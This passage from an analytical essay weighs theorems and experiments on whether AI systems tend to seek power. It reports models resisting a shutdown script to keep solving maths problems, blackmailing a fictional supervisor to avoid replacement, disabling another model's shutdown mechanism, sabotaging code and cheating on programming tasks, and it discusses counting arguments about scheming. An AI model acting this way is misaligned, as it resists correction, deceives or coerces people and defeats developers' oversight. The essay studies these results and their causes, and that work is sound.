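Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it is a claim about designers and training methods, and the theorem does not support it.

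Two later papers tried to bring the mathematics closer to trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that agents act optimally and required only that someone could redirect, or "retarget", the agent by changing an input to its decision-making, such as the reward function used in training. Suppose every setting that makes the agent choose the smaller of two sets of outcomes has *n* counterparts of its own that make it choose the larger set. Then the settings that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least *n* to one.

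They illustrated this with a simplified Pac-Man who can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a Pac-Man who maximizes value picks the ghost in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four. The theorem also covers a program with no goal, which reads a number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise goes for fruit. The result therefore depends on how many settings lead to each outcome, not on whether the agent wants anything. The theorem does not cover a "stubborn" program that picks the ghost whatever the input.

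Turner and Tadepalli also discussed *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords and other treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasure could not send it anywhere else. Making swords worth more than keys can send an algorithm that explores further to the sword in another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable training methods will generally be easier to retarget, because a method is useful when people can aim it at many tasks.

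This makes the theorem more relevant to capable systems, but it is also partly reassuring. Developers who can redirect an agent by changing its reward function can also choose a setting that doesn't lead to power-seeking, if they can recognize one. Turner and Tadepalli listed agents that share human interests among the cases where their results are not a concern, but noted that nobody yet knows how to align highly intelligent agents.

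Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, included training in the mathematical model. They assumed that an agent learns some goal, and considered every goal that would have produced the same behaviour during training. These goals can differ on anything the agent never encountered. In CoinRun, a game they use as an example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

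Krakovna and Kramar then placed the agent in a new situation where it could shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal assigns a value of 8 to shutdown and values of 1, 2 and 3 to three other new states that the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the 8 with each of the other values produces three more goals. All three fit the training as well as the original, because the agent visited none of these states in training, and all three lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In general, if there are *n* states like these three, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which gives 3/4 for three states, as with the robot.

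The result depends on the assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit, which Krakovna and Kramar listed as a simplification. They also assumed that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that the shutdown state itself is new. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent already trained on the same kind of shutdown. CoinRun is evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards were correct. But the CoinRun agent learned a goal closely related to the intended one, which a random choice among all the goals that fit would not usually produce.

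Turner's own interpretation of the theorems has changed. In the introduction to his May 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that most possible objectives "would incentivize a highly intelligent AI to take over the world". He also thought it about 70% likely that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. He later called the optimal-policy setting a misleading way to think about alignment, and said the first paper had wrongly treated reward as something a trained agent tries to obtain. By September 2024 he no longer felt so pessimistic about the technical problem, though he still thought the theorems informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes. He had changed his mind about how closely trained agents resemble the agents in the theorems, but nobody had found an error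 in the proofs.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad holds that the argument for catastrophe must show that agents will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than that power is useful and agents will pursue it. He objects that the theorem on optimal policies mainly concerns shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but an agent with that tendency isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone.

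Under Turner's technical definition, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it might have. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. To conclude that seeking power would lead to catastrophe, one also has to make claims about the agent's goals and how far it would go to achieve them.

Thorstad also describes a way to reverse the theorem's conclusion by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that each involve some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the action that leads there gives the agent more options.

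The robot example illustrates the objection. If Dreamland has ten states and the three outcomes beyond the junction stay the same, there are 13 final states. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so random rewards favour Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases, or about 77%. The share of random goals that favour staying in the outside world has fallen from 75% to 23%, although nothing about that world has changed.

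| Where the "off" action leads | Final states if off | Final states if on | Random rewards that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shutdown | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Dreamland, with each state valued separately | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Dreamland, with all ten states valued alike | 1 in effect | 3 | 75% |

Someone who accepts the 77% must conclude that the danger is easy to remove, since developers could offer their agents a Dreamland. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another, and would value all ten states alike. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but thinks accepting it means giving up the method of counting outcomes. If ten states can count as one because an agent doesn't care about the differences between them, then the three outcomes beyond the junction might also count as one.

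A defender could answer that the outside world varies in more ways that an agent's goals might distinguish than the inside of a switched-off machine does. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about which differences the agent's goals are sensitive to, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

Thorstad also objects to the idea that an agent which accepts shutdown is lucky to have its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because people don't acquire their values by randomly reassigning them.

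The analogy is a good reply to anyone who treats the count as a forecast, but it is weaker as reassurance, because raising a person and training a neural network are very different processes. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could know which outcome people prefer without caring about it, as Turner pointed out in his dissertation. Thorstad also uses an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as evidence. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it answered that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. An answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

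### What holds for an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney thinks the original idea is partly true despite these criticisms, and tries to prove that part without relying on reward functions over states. In his model an agent makes a series of choices that lead, partly by chance, to final outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, but nobody knows its utility function. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the function at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any pattern of preferences. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

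He proves several versions of the claim. If one option lets a random agent do everything another option does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, since a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has. Money and computing power fit less well, because they would have to help with every possible goal.

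In most real choices between two options, each option opens some possibilities that the other closes. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

The choice in his proof can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, for a probability of 1/4. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the disaster, and about 0.92 from the other option. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 0.25 by making that outcome likelier, and about 0.11 by ruling out another. So agents that are easy to please prefer to rule out the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to please prefer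 a better chance of the best. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, nobody can say which option gives it more power, if power is meant to predict its choice.

The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With nearly any goal, an agent would do better to seek such power than to settle for little influence, unless it already expects to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for such power, the theorem would predict much less. So Tarsney's result matters most to someone who already expects a single AI system to get far ahead of everyone else. It doesn't show whether that will happen. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, though he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent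 agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends order a pizza together and each would accept any toppings the others suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from similar assumptions and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, so she can care about which action she takes as well as what results from it. If she faces a single choice between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one of them is "acquire resources".

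Gallow does find three biases. Under a further assumption about how desires are distributed, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. She is also more likely to choose actions that give her more choices later. In many cases, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

The bias towards later choices is the one in the robot example, where three plans involve staying on and one involves shutting down. The bias towards keeping her desires has a similar explanation. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, and changing her desires would guarantee that she chose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever she prefers. So there are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If she values each result independently, keeping her desires is best two times in three.

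However, an agent that prefers more choices may not prefer to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Killing everyone might also reduce the number of choices Sia faces, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

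A reader of a draft objected that comparing whole plans in pairs misses the point, because most plans might begin with improving technology even if any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied that Sia would be biased towards such plans because there are more of them, but biased against them because they leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also thought critics who disliked his way of sampling desires should say what distribution they would use instead. That is a fair request, and it applies to everyone who relies on claims about "most goals".

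Some philosophers doubt even the parts that Gallow accepts. Gallow considers keeping one's final goals unchanged the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and criticizes the two existing accounts.

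### Whether capable agents maximize expected utility

Tarsney and Gallow both assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. The usual reason to expect this is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose resources for nothing, as Omohundro's circling traveller does. The theorems that support this reasoning are often called coherence theorems, and some people infer from them that any sufficiently capable AI will behave like a maximizer.

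Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, objected in 2018 that maximizing expected utility is too easy a condition to satisfy. A robot that does nothing but twitch satisfies it if every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Yet this robot doesn't seek power. To predict anything dangerous, one has to assume that the agent's utility depends on a narrower range of things, such as how the world ends up, and the theorems don't establish that.

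The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid certain losses without being an expected utility maximizer. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and a new bicycle, or between the bicycle and the same holiday with a worse hotel. It might swap the good holiday for the bicycle and then the bicycle for the worse holiday, ending up with something it likes less than what it had. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Its preferences still have gaps, so it doesn't rank everything on a single scale as an expected utility maximizer does. The philosopher Adam Bales has also concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation fails, although he thinks the way it fails can teach us about how to model advanced AI.

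Tarsney shares these doubts and treats expected utility as an assumption about what it means to be instrumentally rational. This is reasonable, since an agent that works towards a distant result for months would need fairly consistent preferences about that result, or it would undo its own work. But then the reason to expect a maximizer is that people are building agents to do long tasks, which researchers can investigate, rather than that mathematics rules out every other kind of agent.

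### Counting schemers

A 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith examined a similar argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour helps it reach deployment with that goal intact. Fewer goals would make it behave well for the intended reasons. There are therefore more possible schemers than possible honest models that score well, so one might expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith put most weight on a looser version of the argument, that there are many ways to be a schemer and no strong reason to think training avoids them all. He estimated the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

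In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction. Suppose a network has learned the right answers to some yes-or-no questions and then faces 20 new ones. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer the new questions, all of them compatible with what it learned, and only one is completely correct. Judging by counting alone, we would expect the network to do no better than guessing. But trained networks regularly do well on questions they haven't seen, because training strongly favours some ways of answering over others.

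Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work Carlsmith had drawn on, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's internal numbers, which are what training adjusts, instead of patterns of answers. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks will often generalize well.

This reply keeps counting as a valid method, but it makes the argument for scheming harder to complete. Besides showing that schemers could have many different goals, one would have to show that more settings produce a schemer than an honest model. That depends on how simply a network can represent a long-term goal together with a plan to hide it. Belrose and Pope's example doesn't settle the question, because a network that generalizes well from its training could still learn to scheme if scheming were a simple way to score well.

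## Instrumental convergence tested on language models

Whether training tends to produce schemers depends on what trained networks are like. Since 2025, researchers have studied this by giving language models a task and an opportunity to misbehave. If the verbal argument is right, a model in the simplest of these tests should resist shutdown when shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Several models did resist. But a model might do so because staying on helps it finish, because it misunderstood which instruction took priority, because it values survival for its own sake, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story about machines. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and holds the others fixed.

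### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, ran the best-known shutdown test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a version in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

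The models were in much the same position as Omohundro's chess robot. They had a task, shutdown would interrupt it, and no one had instructed them to allow this. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising for that reason.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and changed the instructions given to the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's very next action triggered the shutdown. If the model first saved its work or looked at the script, the run counted as a failure.

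| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived mid-task | 7% |
| At the start, that it must allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Also that this took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task, with no conflict | 100% |

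Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

The last two rows are the most informative about the cause. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted when it learned that it would be wiped, and should have resisted even after its task was finished. The model didn't resist in either case, but it had been instructed to shut down in both, so it could still have a weak preference for survival that the instruction overrode. The results also can't rule out rare failures, since a thousand runs without one are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

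Gemini's written reasoning suggested another cause. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, it included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but the same possibility appeared in 89% of them. The researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up a key will end the game may assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

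Palisade published its own follow-up while the DeepMind team was still writing. According to Thorstad, telling the models in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% when they wrote that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

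Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter wording. The difference may be because Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Palisade considered ambiguity and survival behaviour as explanations for the resistance but thought they "can't be the whole explanation". In the DeepMind team's own test, Palisade's wording also worked less well than the team's.

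So the behaviour depends heavily on phrasing. The DeepMind team treated this as a risk of accidents, because a developer can't foresee every conflict between instructions. They did not treat it as evidence that models pursue aims of their own.

Defenders of the verbal argument replied that this was the reasoning they had always predicted. A model takes on a goal, notices that shutdown would prevent it from achieving that goal, and tries to avoid shutdown. On their view it doesn't matter that the goal came from a prompt and disappears at the end of the session, because almost any other goal would lead to the same behaviour. The DeepMind researchers answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal, because people can restrain a model whose goals come from its instructions by adding a limit in plain words and giving it priority, but this wouldn't work on a model that brings a goal of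 its own to every task.

The disagreement is about whether such limits will hold for agents that work for weeks on difficult projects after much more training on rewards. A short test with easy maths problems can't settle that. Thorstad adds that none of Palisade's tasks involved significant harm, and that most of the trouble after clearer instructions came from one model out of thirteen. The concentration in one model is a good reason not to generalize. The objection about harm would apply to any experiment that a responsible laboratory could run, so it limits what these tests can show but doesn't count much against the hypothesis.

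Later tests varied how strongly a prompt stressed the goal. In a Google DeepMind study that Fortune (2026) reported in April, sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the goal. The researchers noted that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts. But researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz left that language out and found models protecting *other* models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of good interactions with.

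Instrumental convergence does not obviously predict that a model will try to keep another model running, because doing so does nothing for its task. The California researchers told Fortune (2026) that models may be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would do something clearly wrong to avoid replacement. In its best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. The model could threaten to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to VentureBeat, leading models from several companies made this threat in 65% to 96% of runs when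 their goal conflicted with the fictional company's and they also faced replacement.

The researchers then removed the conflict by giving the model no explicit goal and stating in the emails that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities but perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. The simplest form of the verbal argument, in which survival is valuable as a means, does not easily explain this result. If the replacement would pursue the same ends more effectively, the old model's survival does nothing to further them.

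In their written explanations, some models argued that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new model had the same priorities, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. The researchers thought the blackmail probably came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Their experiment showed that models could resort to blackmail without a goal conflict, but it did not isolate which conditions were necessary.

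The setting was also very artificial, presenting the threat, the secret and the deadline together and leaving the model few other options. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that believing in the scenario caused the blackmail. But it gives no support to the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognized the scenario as fictional.

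A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A scenario designed for that purpose can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often models would do anything similar in ordinary work. A reader who takes 96% as an estimate of that frequency is giving the result too much weight.

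### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic has since investigated the cause of the blackmail by changing how it trains its models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Other training, such as practice at completing tasks, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned to predict.

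The second of the three explanations is closest to the verbal argument, since a model trained to complete many tasks might learn that survival helps with all of them. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third was mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while the blackmail test required it to act on its own using tools. The model seemed to treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it the way science fiction usually does. In a related test about sabotaging research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

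Researchers tested the explanation by adding material to the early part of training. A model trained on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well misbehaved less, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Misbehaviour continued to fall during further reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning was causing the blackmail, at least with the methods and amount of training used on these models.

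The researchers also compared several kinds of training data by averaging results from three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
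| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About zero |

The last row is the most informative. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the model could not simply have memorized the right response to the test. But the result depended on Claude revising each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

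Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits for other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it hides a symptom that developers could use to detect the problem. Training on advice did improve the results of an older version of the audit.

These findings suggest that developers can make good behaviour carry over to new situations, but they don't show that it usually does. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Training on examples of good behaviour without the reasons for it did not work well even in similar cases. In the table, thousands of examples very like the test reduced misbehaviour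 only from 22% to 15%.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. None of these is obviously an attempt to survive or gain power, so researchers who looked only for the behaviour that the verbal argument predicts would have missed them.

### Whether the argument needs a single-minded machine

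Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized the verbal argument directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026, a few months before *Teaching Claude Why*. The essay sets out the usual case for expecting AI to seek power. In this argument, developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and then does so in the real world.

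Amodei thinks people who consider this outcome inevitable have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He believes people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often tidy stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. One hidden assumption, he argues, is that a model pursues a single narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal. Amodei has a great deal of relevant experience, but his company sells AI models, so he also has a financial interest in people not considering this outcome inevitable.

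The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply. Yudkowsky and others often used the example of a machine that wanted only paperclips because a single goal is easier to explain. A machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would have the same reasons to gain power. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal that doesn't directly conflict with having it, and he expects the psychological complexity of present models to fall away as they become more capable.

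There is also an argument that a machine with many goals can end up behaving as if it had only one. Suppose a machine wants both staples and paperclips, but has no use for more than a billion staples and always wants more paperclips. It will make the billion staples and then devote everything else to paperclips. On this account, single-mindedness is a conclusion of the argument rather than a hidden assumption. But the conclusion applies to a machine that ranks whole outcomes and steadily works towards the best one, and the experiments give little sign that present models do this.

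Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter, but their content does. A strong enough goal of keeping people in charge would stop a machine from taking control, just as Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing a bank. Amodei's evidence is relevant because human motives include respect for other people's choices. They also include ambition, and he allows that a model could acquire a power-hungry personality from fiction.

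Amodei defends a more moderate argument, that models already behave in many strange ways, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it could threaten humanity as models become more capable. This is also a short verbal argument that leaves a lot out, but it needs less evidence than a claim that disaster is inevitable because it concludes only that the risk is real.

Harlan Stewart, a critic of Amodei, objected that asking for definitive proof puts the burden on the wrong side, since the companies should have to show that their work is safe. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the original argument stronger evidence. An argument can still deserve some weight even if it falls well short of proof.

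### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable. Researchers from a fellowship programme at his company, with outside colleagues, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

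They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

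In a simple example, a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, which is how the researchers scored each automatic check on a piece of code. A model that is wrong in 40% of runs averages 0.6. Its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The error is the sum of the two, 0.40, and error-incoherence is 0.24 divided by 0.40, or 60%. A model that is wrong every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

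The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate.

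The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

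In a test with 320 answers per question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. In the example above, averaging four answers would cut variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 60% to about 27%. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues inferred that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives good reasons to doubt this. Their incoherence measure describes only what share of the errors is inconsistent, so a model with very few errors can score as highly incoherent. For example, a model that is wrong in 1% of runs has an error-incoherence of 99%. A model that blackmailed somebody in one run out of a hundred would get the same score, even if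 it planned that attempt carefully from start to finish.

Another part of the criticism is that in most experiments, errors stayed as consistent or became more consistent as models grew. With another family of models, Gemma 3, this was true of four out of five groups of questions. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for agreement between separate runs, and that they had overstated some implications. They had not studied whether the mistakes *within* a run fit together, which is what matters for a plan to seize power. One commenter compared the term with the misleading names that McDermott had criticized fifty years earlier.

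The paper also includes a short, reassuring argument that systems that work towards a fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems that change over time, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. The critic replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare in that sense, yet developers build them by training for that ability. The paper's argument makes the mistake of counting possibilities without considering which ones training selects, and here the mistake makes the danger look smaller instead of larger.

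The finding that present models' errors vary more when they reason for longer is still useful, but it comes from tasks that Hägele and colleagues believed had clear and correct targets. They expected consistent errors to dominate if developers trained a capable model towards the wrong target.

### Machines that misread wishes

The fear of giving a machine the wrong goal is one of the oldest in this field. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. Its owner asks it to get his mother out of a burning building and as far away as possible, and it does so by making the building explode, which throws her out. It seemed that anyone instructing a powerful machine would have to write down everything people care about, and that any omission could be disastrous.

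In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had undermined part of this case. He said that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that anyone could consult its judgement. Nobody needed to write out human values by hand, because a trained model already provided a usable approximation. Barnett said this did not solve alignment as a whole. But he thought people who had expected a usable description of human values to be very hard to obtain should now be more optimistic, and that some had not changed their minds as they should.

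Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never expected an advanced machine to misunderstand people, and that the difficulty was making it *care* about what it understood. They had support in Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* and in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes a machine that knows its programmers meant something else and carries on anyway. Others pointed out that a judge that does well on everyday questions might fail if a much more capable system searched hard for outcomes that the judge would wrongly approve.

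These replies defend the careful version of the argument, but they don't fully answer Barnett. He distinguished a machine that understands human values from a description of those values that people can use, and he argued that the description had arrived sooner than expected. The well-known illustrations, such as the exploding building, also gave many readers the impression that misunderstanding was the main danger. GPT-4's good judgement should make anyone who feared AI partly for that reason less worried. It is much less informative for people who feared only machines that understand human values but don't care about them, because both sides expected capable machines to have such judgement.

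In the DeepMind shutdown test, a few plain sentences about priorities were enough to change what Gemini did. This gives Barnett some further support, because such sentences would not have worked on the wish-granting devices in older arguments.

### Reward hacking

The distinction between knowing and caring matters most when a model can score highly without producing the intended result. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way that developers didn't intend. The short verbal argument for expecting it is that training strengthens whatever raises the score, and the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, so a capable learner will find ways to score highly without doing what people want.

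This prediction has held up well. The simulated claw that only appeared to grasp a ball is an early example. Language models have since cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the software environment that scores them, which Amodei lists among the behaviours developers have already seen. These systems differ greatly, which is good evidence that the argument applies generally.

This argument has advantages over the one about power. Its central premise, that training strengthens high-scoring behaviour, describes what the training procedure does. The argument doesn't require a model to plan or have long-term goals. Developers can also observe what it predicts in an ordinary training run, so they could have found out quickly if it were wrong. Examples of cheating don't establish the further claim that such training leads to a model that seeks control of its own scoring.

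The argument also did not predict everything that followed from cheating. In an experiment that Amodei describes, Anthropic trained Claude in environments where cheating was possible and told it not to cheat. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers stopped this other behavior by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the training better.

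The cheating was allowed in one case and forbidden in the other, so the instruction must have changed what the model learned from cheating. Amodei's explanation is that a model that breaks a rule comes to see itself as a bad person and behaves accordingly. This is an interpretation, but it is hard to explain why permitting the cheating helps if cheating leads to other misbehaviour simply by teaching a model to pursue rewards by any means. The result also weakens the complaint that researchers find misbehaviour only in artificial set-ups, because Anthropic used environments from its real training. Amodei also replies, more broadly, that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

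### When models recognize the test

Summerfield and colleagues, who compared research on scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language, criticized the scheming research for relying too much on anecdotes. A striking transcript shows only that a model produced an output once, perhaps after researchers had tried many prompts. Without a control condition, nobody can tell whether the model was pursuing a goal, following a hint or continuing a story. The first reports of shutdown resistance and blackmail are open to this criticism. The DeepMind test and *Teaching Claude Why* are much less open to it, because the researchers changed the instructions or the training and measured the effect.

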